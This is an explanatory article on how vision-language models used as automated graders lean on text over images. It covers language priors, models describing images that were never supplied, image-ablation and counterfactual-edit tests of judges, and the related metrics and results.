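# Text dominance and language priors when vision-language models grade answers about images

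## How a vision-language model grades an answer about an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. When such a model answers an open question about a photograph, comparing its answer with a stored solution rarely settles whether the answer is good, and human graders are slow and expensive. Developers therefore use other vision-language models for much of the grading. A model used this way is called a vision-language judge, or judge for short. It receives a question, an image and one or more answers, and returns a score or a preference. Developers use the grades to compare models and to train them.

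Much of what makes an answer look good is its wording, and a vision-language model can grade the wording while making little use of the image. Researchers call it text dominance when the text determines an output that should depend on the image. It often results from a language prior, which is what the model expects to be true from the words alone.

### What goes in and what comes out

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) is an early benchmark for such judges. It contains 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, along with answers from six models and human grades for those answers. The judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, picked the better of two answers with ties allowed, and ranked whole batches. GPT-4V, the strongest judge tested, matched the human choice on 64% of pairs of answers, or 77% when ties were excluded. Its 1-to-5 scores agreed less well with the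 human scores, with a correlation of 0.49. Several weaker judges gave nearly every answer about a 4.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used another scale in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked the model to give a single answer one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

A reward model returns only a number. Developers train it to give the higher number to the better answer in each preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question about the same image, with one labeled as better. The number is useful mainly for comparing answers to the same question.

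For pairwise judging, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, use a compact notation. Each example holds a question $Q$, an image $I$, the answer $y^c$ that people chose and the answer $y^r$ that they rejected. The judge $f$ receives all four, without the labels, and returns one of the answers. Over $N$ examples its accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\big]$$

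The bracket equals 1 when the judge picks the human choice and 0 otherwise, so a judge that agrees with people on 660 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 66%. Coin flips would give 50%. The same formula works for a reward model $R$, where a pair counts as correct when $R(Q, I, y^c)$ is larger than $R(Q, I, y^r)$.

This measures agreement with people, who make mistakes. Zou and colleagues found many wrong labels in the two benchmarks they used and corrected them by hand before testing any judge. In one case, the annotators had preferred an answer that reported a single track in the snow, although the photograph shows several.

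### The park's name

In one example from Zou and colleagues, the question is what a park is called, and the photograph does not show the name. Answer A is that the name is not visible. Answer B gives a name and adds the false detail that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose A, but the judge model, given the same image and grading instructions, chose B. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the picture contains no sign indicating the name. The model could get the relevant fact from the image but did not apply it when grading.

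The usual instructions make this easier. A common prompt lists "accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth, and level of detail" as criteria. Zou and colleagues point out that only accuracy requires the image. Someone who hadn't seen the photograph could compare A and B on the other four criteria and would probably prefer B, because it responds to the question, commits to a name and offers evidence. Only looking at the bench would change that preference. The prompt gives no weights, so a judge that counted each criterion equally could favor B four to one despite its invented name.

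Helpfulness is not entirely separate from accuracy, because an answer with an invented name helps nobody. Judging helpfulness therefore also requires checking the answer against the image. From the text alone, a model can judge only whether an answer looks helpful. It can still give a verdict on that basis, and Zou and colleagues found a preference for the more detailed answer across the judges they tested.

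### Language priors

Models relied on text over images before they were used as judges. The problem first drew attention in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering short questions about pictures, where many questions in the standard VQA dataset could be answered almost without the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". For questions starting "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest was right 87% of the time. These patterns arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none.

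A model can still learn which answer goes with which opening words when answers are balanced only across the whole dataset, so each question needs different answers on different images. *Yin and Yang* (2015) describes an early version for yes/no questions about clipart scenes, in which workers rearranged the scene until the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to photographs. They showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one on which the same question made sense but had a different answer. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. The workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, which can happen when the answer rarely varies, as with the color of a banana.

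On the original dataset, a model without access to images scored 48%, while the best model with access scored 60%. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same trained models on the balanced data, the scores fell to 41% and 54%. Retraining on the full balanced set brought the better model back to 59%, so the images did contain the missing information. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made the test harder by giving the training and test sets different common answers for every type of question, so a model that relies on a memorized prior tends to answer wrongly.

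Newer benchmarks also included questions that models could answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) responded with MMStar, a set of questions on which language models score close to random guessing when they have no image. In tests reported in *HumanVQA* (November 2026), models that scored between 57% and 94% with the image still scored between 49% and 60% without it.

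### Describing images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how current models answer questions about an image when none is supplied and the prompt doesn't say it is missing. They sent 200 such questions, in 20 categories, as plain text. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Without any images, Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas license plate, counted 98 people in a crowd and diagnosed an acute stroke from a brain scan. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models confidently described visual details 90% to 100% of the time.

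They call the behavior a mirage when there is no image, and a hallucination when there is an image but it does not support the model's statement. Mirages were less common in the consumer apps than through the programming interfaces, which automated grading generally uses. If an image is lost on the way to a judge, the verdict may therefore give no sign of it.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) later found similar rates in other models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, they measured rates of 57% to 75% across 14 models, using relevant, unrelated and blank images.

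Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed and divided each score by the score with images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat overstates how well the models do without images, because it doesn't account for correct guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, a ratio of 63%. Reducing both scores by the 25 percentage points expected from random guessing lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still substantial for a model that can't see the images.

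Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every large multimodal model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

When images were removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess than if the prompt didn't mention the removal. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They concede that they did not identify the mechanism, and an instruction to guess may change answers in other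 ways. Either way, benchmark builders who ask a model to guess in order to screen out questions it can answer without the image will miss some of them.

Their remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 right without image | Gemini-2.5-Pro right without image | Gemini-3-Pro right without image | Questions left |
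|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 456 | 468 | 335 | 240 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 | 877 | 984 | 758 | 514 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 1,730 | 829 | 858 | 772 | 428 |

B-Clean removes 74% to 77% of the questions, but this doesn't show that three quarters of them can be solved from the text, because the method also removes questions that a model answers correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. The method also leaves behind questions whose most plausible answer is wrong. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues offer the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The cleaning matters for that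 comparison because it changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

### Why the text wins, and what attention can show

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on trillions of words, then train the combination to produce the right answer given a question and an image. When the question alone makes the answer likely, the image can do little to reduce the training loss. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also attributes mirages to training, which ordinarily never includes blank or mismatched images paired with the correct response. Adding such examples cut the mirage rate across 10 base models from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models then also declined some questions with good images.

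In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) painted a colored square matched to the task on every training image for a model that controls a robot arm. The model never learned to use the square, apparently because the written instruction already identified the task.

Other researchers have tried to measure the imbalance inside the network. A vision-language model cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of the image. As it produces each word of output, it assigns every input token an attention weight, which sets how much of that token's content flows into the next step. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the average weight on a text token with the average weight on an image token:

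$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

Here $A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention on text and non-text tokens, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of those tokens. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this Modality Dominance Index was 2.3 in the first two layers and 33 in the last two, where the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token.

The ratio is less damning than it sounds because image tokens far outnumbered text tokens. The average input held about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens, and the image tokens together still received 54% of the attention. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the ratio to attention being spread over so many image tokens. They tested this idea in models for audio, time series and graphs by repeating the non-text tokens, which raised the index even though it added no new information.

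Wu and colleagues also discarded 90% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, keeping the most informative ones. The index fell from 15.6 to 3.5, while accuracy stayed at about 33%. Discarding the same share at random lowered the index just as far, but accuracy dropped to 30%, so the index does not track how well the model uses the picture. Among the questions with the highest text dominance, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that attention goes to the wrong place. It shows at least as clearly that an answer can depend heavily on the image while most of the attention per token goes to the text.

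One reason is that every layer mixes information between tokens, so by the late layers a text token may carry content that came from the image. Wu and colleagues call their measures diagnostic, not causal. Causal evidence requires an intervention, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two: blocking the attention between chosen tokens, and replacing a token's internal state with the one produced by a different input. Blocking shows whether the output gets worse without a connection, but not whether the model normally relies on it, so the replacement test is also needed. Using related methods, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the image tokens with the most influence on an answer often lie outside the object in question.

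Researchers can also measure the influence of text without examining a model's internals, by giving it text that conflicts with the image. Xie and Alanwar showed six open models a marker on a ruled line, together with a sentence that placed it somewhere slightly different. Between 39% and 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. In a second test, they recolored familiar objects, such as making a banana purple, and asked for the color. Naming the object in the question made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the color shown, yet they still reported it on 64% to 79% of clear images. Because the influence of text varies so much with the task, each judge has to be tested for it directly, most simply by having the judge grade answers without the image.

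### From one wrong grade to many

A wrong answer misleads the user who receives it, but a wrong grade can affect a model's training, because developers use grades to choose training data and set rewards. Suppose a developer has a model write two answers for each of 100,000 photographs and keeps the judge's choices as preference pairs. When a question asks about something the photograph does not show, a judge like the one in the park example prefers the answer that invents it. The policy, which is the model in training, then learns to invent details. More data from this judge does not help, because its errors consistently favor invented details. A reward model affects the policy more directly. The policy writes several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so even a small bonus for unsupported detail is applied at every update.

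Overall accuracy can hide a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers that come with plausible explanations. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping the answers the same and changing only the accompanying explanation. The judges rejected only 42% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, and 29% or 30% when there was a plausible one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected slightly more with an explanation. Because the judges as a group also accepted more of the correct answers, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58% to between 56% and 57%. A developer tracking only accuracy would have seen little change, but a policy trained on the verdicts would have been rewarded for a larger share of its wrong answers.

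## Testing a judge by taking the image away

One way to test whether a judge uses the image is to remove it and have the judge grade the same answers again, which researchers call image ablation. If the verdicts stay the same, the text was enough to produce them. If they change, the image had some influence, though it may have made the verdicts worse.

### Running the test

The tester starts with pairs of answers that people have already compared and checks the human labels, since a wrong label counts against a judge that read the image correctly. The judge grades every pair with the image, and the tester records each verdict as well as the total. The judge then grades the same pairs with no image, a black image or an unrelated one, while everything else stays fixed, including the order of the two answers, the settings and the model version. The tester compares the two runs in overall accuracy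 and pair by pair.

If the runs with and without images use different model versions, any gap between them mixes the effect of the missing image with the difference between the models. *HumanVQA* compared Gemini 2.5's answers with images to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's answers without them, because the team had lost access to Gemini 2.5 by the time they ran the questions without images.

A single run without the image can also mislead, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, illustrates this with a model that answers questions rather than judges. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the benchmark's 522 tasks, and 6.6% when the researchers removed the visual material. In three attempts without the visual material, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. It was mostly guessing on questions with two possible answers.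 Every pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so a judge without an image has far more chances to guess correctly.

### What takes the image's place

Removing the image shows how accurately the judge can grade from the text alone. Some models do not run without an image, so *HumanVQA* used a plain gray image of the original size for eight of these.

Replacing the image with a black one keeps the input format the same, so a changed verdict can't come from the format. A black image also provides no evidence for claims about a street or a chart, so a reliable judge should lower its score or decline to grade.

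An unrelated image tests whether the judge detects a conflict, because it contains plenty of visual detail but none that matches the answer. It can give different results from a blank image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that four proprietary judges changed more verdicts for a blank image than for an unrelated one.

Damaging the image is not enough to test whether a judge needs it. When Cai and colleagues gave nine judges compressed or noisy images, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected rose from 41% to 44% with compression and to 42.5% with noise, but most of the image content was still readable.

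### What the prompt says about the image

A tester can remove the image but leave the judge's instructions, which usually refer to one, unchanged. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish question-answering benchmark, did this. The model may then respond as if it had an image, as in the mirages Asadi and colleagues found. This version of the test reproduces what happens when a grading pipeline accidentally loses an image.

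Researchers can instead tell the judge that something may be missing. *MoGround* (2026), a study of models distracted by one of their inputs, uses a prompt that instructs the model to answer from whatever it has, to guess if it can't decide, and not to abstain. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing. If judges behave the same way, disclosing that the image is missing would lower their accuracy without it and make them appear to rely on images more. Zou and colleagues did not publish their prompt for judging without an image, so it is unclear how its wording affected their results.

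A prompt may also let the judge decline. The test then measures whether the judge detects that the evidence is missing, rather than how well it guesses.

### The image reliance score

Zou and colleagues subtract a judge's accuracy without the image from its accuracy with the image, and call the difference the image reliance score:

$$\text{IRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Q_i, I_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Q_i, y_i^c, y_i^r) = y_i^c\big]$$

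The experiments used the 7,756 pairwise comparisons in MLLM-as-a-Judge and the 1,247 in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark drawn from seven datasets. VL-RewardBench is harder by design because its builders kept only pairs on which several small models made mistakes. The accuracies and scores below are in percent and percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With image | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With image | IRS |
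|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

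Including the image never raised a judge's score by more than about four points, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without it. For GPT-4o, the gain on that benchmark was about 77 pairs out of 7,756. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges are "nearly blind to images".

This is too strong for VL-RewardBench, where the judges had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4o was only 11.1 points above chance with the image, and it lost 3.2 of them. As with the MMMU-Pro scores, the comparison is fairer after subtracting the accuracy expected from chance, $c$. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in models that answer questions about images, gives this formula for the share that survives:

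$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

By this measure, GPT-4o kept 94% of its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 71% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 88% and 59%, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B kept 82% and 58%. About two fifths of the last two models' modest success on VL-RewardBench therefore depended on the image. The formula doesn't work for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on VL-RewardBench because they scored below 50% even with the image.

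The choice of pairs also limits the score. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read the answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge without the images and pick the more informative one, and people had preferred that answer in 68% of pairs. Always choosing the more informative answer would therefore be more accurate than any judge in the table. When the text predicts the label this well, even a judge that uses the image well has little room to gain from it. For every judge on both benchmarks, the image helped more on the remaining pairs, where people preferred the less informative answer. A tester who wants to know whether a judge can use the image should report those pairs separately.

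### Changed verdicts behind a small gap

A small image reliance score doesn't mean that few verdicts changed. Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs with and without the image, with these invented results:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 56 | 10 |
| **Wrong with image** | 9 | 25 |

The judge is right on 66 pairs with the image and 65 without it, so its score is 1 point. Adding the image changed 19 verdicts, correcting 10 and making 9 wrong. Either the judge responds to the image but often misreads it, or its verdicts are unstable. Another judge could get the same score by changing a single verdict, which would mean it hardly responds to the image at all. Better vision might improve the first judge, but the second would first have to start using the image.

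We cannot distinguish these cases from the published accuracies, or tell how precise the score is, because that depends on how many verdicts changed. If $b$ pairs become right and $c$ become wrong when the image is added, the standard error of the gap is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. In the invented example it is 4.4 points, far more than the gap. If 19% of verdicts also changed in the tests by Zou and colleagues, the 95% margin would be about 1 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 2.4 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 on the first benchmark would then be barely distinguishable from zero, as would several of the scores on the second.

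Some verdicts change even when the input does not, so the tester should also run the judge twice with the image and count those changes. If 15 of 100 verdicts change between identical runs, 19 changes after an ablation are weak evidence that the image mattered. Prompt changes need a similar control. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), a study of 13 judges labeling text that came with irrelevant images, counts how many labels differ between the text alone and the text with an image. The researchers then keep the image and delete only the paragraph that tells the judge to ignore it, which shows how much a prompt edit alone can change the labels.

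### Scoring one answer with a black image

Removing the image also works as a test for judges that score one answer at a time. The right response is clearer for them because they can give a low score when the evidence is missing, while a pairwise judge still has to pick an answer. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models this way on 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and an answer. The images came from 29 existing benchmarks and included photographs, charts, medical scans and app screens. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote three new questions for each image, and 12 people picked the best one and rejected any that a reader could answer without the image. Three other models wrote the answers.

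Each judge wrote feedback and then gave a score from 1 to 10, first for the original sample and then for an altered version. There were nine kinds of alteration, with about 200 samples for each. Four of them left the meaning intact, such as rotating the image, and there the score should stay the same. The other five removed or swapped the question, the image or both, and there the score should fall. Lee and colleagues measure the fall with a quantity they call Bias-Deviation. If $s$ is the original score and $s'$ the score after the alteration, it is the average of

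$$\frac{\max(s - s',\, 0)}{s - 1}$$

over all answers with an original score above 1. The denominator is the largest fall possible. A score that falls from 9 to 8 gives 1/8, or 0.125, and one that falls from 9 to 1 gives 1. A score that stays the same or rises gives 0. The measure is uneven, since a fall of one point from 2 to 1 also counts as 1.

Because rises in score count as zero and falls do not, random variation produces a positive value. For GPT-4.1 mini, Lee and colleagues report a variance of 0.5 between repeated runs. If that is typical of a single answer's score and the variation is roughly normal, chance alone would give about 0.05 for an answer that starts at 9. The model's result with a black image was 0.049, so the image may have had no effect on its scores.

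| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.751 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.539 | 0.838 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.596 | 0.986 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.296 |
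| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.989 | 0.208 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.547 | 0.976 | 0.516 |

With a black image, an answer that started at 9 would fall to about 1.7 at Gemini-3-Pro's rate, but only to about 7.5 at GPT-5.1's. Most judges were closer to GPT-5.1. Of the 30 sets of results, 21 had rates below 0.3. Four of the models account for two sets each because they ran both with and without reasoning.

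In one example, the question required a calculation using numbers from the image. The judge praised the reasoning as relevant to the image when it was present. When a black image replaced it, the judge still gave a high score because the arithmetic was sound, and did not address where the numbers came from.

Even a perfect judge might not reach 1. One of the sample questions asks whether the front of a large logistics building is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal. Someone who had never seen the picture would say metal, and could reasonably give that answer more than the lowest score. Questions like this passed the human screening, so part of the shortfall reflects answers that are plausible without the image. These questions can't explain the gap between Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1, because both models graded the same samples.

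When the question is removed along with the image, the judge sees only the answer. The average rose to 0.547 in this test, but GPT-5.1 still reached only 0.200, meaning its scores barely depended on whether it had anything to check the answer against.

### The wrong question and the wrong image

When Lee and colleagues swapped in an unrelated question, nearly every judge gave the answer close to the lowest score, and the average was 0.976. The average was 0.516 when they swapped in an unrelated image instead. A judge can detect the wrong question just by reading, but it has to compare the text with the picture to detect the wrong image. The image mismatch is no subtler, since anyone who looks can tell elephants from a financial report.

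In one example, the question was about sums of money in a report from a hunger relief program in Missouri, and the replacement image showed elephants. The judge identified the image as unrelated but stated that this did not affect the task. It then checked whether the answer was consistent with itself and gave it a high score. As with the park's name, the model identified the relevant fact but did not take it into account when grading.

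The OpenAI models had the widest gaps among the strong judges. GPT-5.1 scored 1.000 for unrelated questions and 0.296 for unrelated images, and o3 scored 0.986 and 0.337. Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on both, so the weakness is not inherent in this kind of model. Lee and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the difference between models.

### Reasoning and model size

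Reasoning before the verdict helped with black images in all four models tested with and without it. The gain was large for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (0.113 to 0.391) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.539 to 0.680), but tiny for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.278 to 0.291). With unrelated images, the effect was small and inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.862 to 0.905, while Opus and Haiku each fell by about 0.01.

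Among the open models, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with a black image than the non-reasoning version, scoring 0.177 against 0.336. Reasoning is not enough by itself, since o3 and GPT-5.1 both ran at high reasoning effort. A judge can use its reasoning to check the answer's logic, as in the calculation example, without looking at the image again.

Larger models were not reliably better. With a black image, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.141 at 7 billion parameters and 0.082 at 72 billion. LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained specifically for judging, fell from 0.238 to 0.147 between the same two sizes, and from 0.452 to 0.250 when the image was unrelated instead of black. The larger LLaVA-Critic was steadier when an alteration left the meaning intact, which is desirable, but a judge should not stay steady when the image is missing. A developer who switches to a larger judge therefore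 needs to repeat the ablation.

### Is the judge being asked the impossible?

A judge that must give a number has no proper way to respond to a black image. It might treat the image as a loading failure and grade what it can, as a human examiner might with a badly scanned page. A high score would then reflect the lack of a better option, and the test would overstate the judge's reliance on text.

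To check this, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges and let them answer "N/A" when they could not assess the response. They excluded these abstentions and found that the overall results changed little, which they take as support for the original test. But the overall figures combine all nine alterations, and the strength of the objection differs greatly between the black image alone and the black image with the question also missing.

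The table below adds a more generous calculation, which counts every abstention as a full reduction of 1.

| Judge | Black image: abstained | Bias-Deviation on the rest | Counting abstentions as 1 | Black image, no question: abstained | Bias-Deviation on the rest | Counting abstentions as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.8% | 0.123 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 0.148 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 16.1% | 0.162 | 0.30 | 95.6% | 0.117 | 0.96 |
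| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 4.9% | 0.146 | 0.19 | 20.1% | 0.238 | 0.39 |

The objection is largely right for two of the three judges when both the question and the image are missing. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL scored only 0.337 and 0.410 when they had to give a number, but they declined to grade nearly every answer when allowed to. The forced scores greatly understated how well they could detect the missing evidence.

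The objection fails when only the image is missing. The judges were allowed to decline but seldom did, and they still gave high scores to the answers they graded. Even with every abstention counted as a success, none of the three judges scored above 0.30. A readable question and a plausible answer were apparently enough for them to treat the case as gradable.

The judges again differed on unrelated images, with Qwen3-VL abstaining on 45% of them, LLaVA-Critic on 9% and GPT-5 mini on 4%. A pipeline that permits abstention would therefore catch many mixed-up images with Qwen3-VL as the judge but almost none with GPT-5 mini. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test on Gemini-3-Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, which had done best without the option to abstain.

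### Results from newer judges

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges, including newer models, and gave blank images to 11 of them. Each judge had to accept or reject a single answer, which was right or wrong according to the source dataset. Human preferences about style therefore could not influence the labels, whereas they can in the benchmarks Zou and colleagues used.

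Cai and colleagues measured how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones with a quantity from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of 0, however strict it is. With the real images and no explanations, the 14 judges rejected an average of 23% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. A judge with those rates would have a $d'$ of about 0.54.

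Each of the 11 judges graded answers with no explanation and with three kinds of explanation, which makes 44 comparisons between real and blank images. Blank images lowered $d'$ in 40 of them. The comparisons are not independent, since the same judges and questions recur, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The judges got usable information from the images. However, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when shown the real images, so a judge can pass an ablation test and still grade poorly.

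## Testing whether the verdict follows the content of the image

Image ablation shows whether a verdict depends on having an image, but not whether it depends on what the image shows. Suppose a judge accepts the statement that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, then rejects it when a black image replaces the chart. The judge may have checked the bar's color, or it may accept any plausible statement about a chart and reject any statement paired with a blank image. A tester can distinguish these explanations by recoloring the bar and leaving the rest of the chart unchanged.

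### Images that change labels without informing them

*It's Not What the Image Shows* demonstrates how much an irrelevant image can affect a judge. The researchers collected 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" that can be figurative or literal. Thirteen vision-language models labeled how each sentence used its phrase, choosing from four labels between fully figurative and fully literal. Each model was given every sentence alone, with an image of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the image, so no label should have changed.

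An image showing the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one showing the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. Deleting only the instruction to ignore the image changed 11.6%. GPT-5.2's labels changed least, by 10.0% with the right meaning, 9.1% with the wrong meaning and 7.7% with the instruction deleted. When a model gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning shown. The images therefore changed the labels but did not tend to move them toward what the images showed.

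As with a small image reliance score, overall accuracy hid these changes. The models agreed with the human majority on 54.4% of labels without an image, 53.7% with the right meaning and 54.7% with the wrong one.

Both images showed some meaning of the phrase, so the study did not test a completely unrelated picture. Lee and colleagues tested unrelated pictures by adding random images to text-only grading tasks. The judges' scores moved by an average of about a tenth of the largest possible change. The two results are compatible because a small shift in score can still change the label of a borderline case.

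### Editing the image and keeping the text

Khanbayov and Kurban built a test in which only the content of the image changes. Each item has a question, an image and written reasoning that reaches the correct answer. They copied the reasoning and inserted one false statement about the image, worded so that the text alone should not reveal the error. They then made a counterfactual image edit, changing the image so that the statement became true. The judge grades the identical altered reasoning twice, once with the original image and once with the edited one. A judge that checks the statement against the image should reject the reasoning the first time and accept it the second.

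In ChartQA, the edit changes the value of a bar in a chart. The ScienceQA items are questions about the capital of a state highlighted on a map of the United States, and the edit highlights a different state. The MathVista items are yes/no questions comparing bars, and the edit resizes a bar. HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations and visual illusions, also has yes/no answers.

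Some verdicts change whenever the image file changes at all. To measure this, Khanbayov and Kurban also re-encoded each original image, which alters the file but not what it shows. They call the difference between the two rates of change the Verdict Grounding Score:

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after the truth-changing edit, and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share that change after the re-encoding. A judge that is always right scores 1, and a judge that ignores the image scores 0 because neither change affects its verdicts.

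The score measures only whether verdicts depend on the content of the image. A judge that is always wrong also scores 1, because its verdicts change with every edit. Image content can also make grading worse. Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that an answer named and told 12 judges that the box marked the visual evidence. The box did not change which answers were correct, but the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell from 57.5% to 50.3%.

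### Why a judge that reads the image can score low

A judge can get a low grounding score because it ignores the image or because it fails to detect the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore pair the score with a detection probe, which uses only the original image. The judge scores the correct answer and the copy with the false statement, and the detection rate is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

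The two measurements are connected. For example, a chart's tallest bar may be red, with a correct answer that calls it red and a false one that calls it blue.

1. With the original chart, the judge scores the correct answer higher if it reads the bar as red. If it misreads the bar as green, both answers look wrong and get the same score. The detection rate therefore equals the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, $\pi_1$.
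2. The judge rejects the false answer with the original chart whether it reads red or green, because neither is blue.
3. The edit turns the bar blue. The judge now accepts the false answer only if it reads the new color. Its verdicts therefore change as often as it reads an edited image correctly, so $\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \pi_2$.
4. Subtracting the changes after re-encoding gives $\text{VGS} = \pi_2 - \Delta_{\text{null}}$.

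Combining steps 1 and 4 gives the share of missed edits:

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = \text{detection rate} - \text{VGS} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

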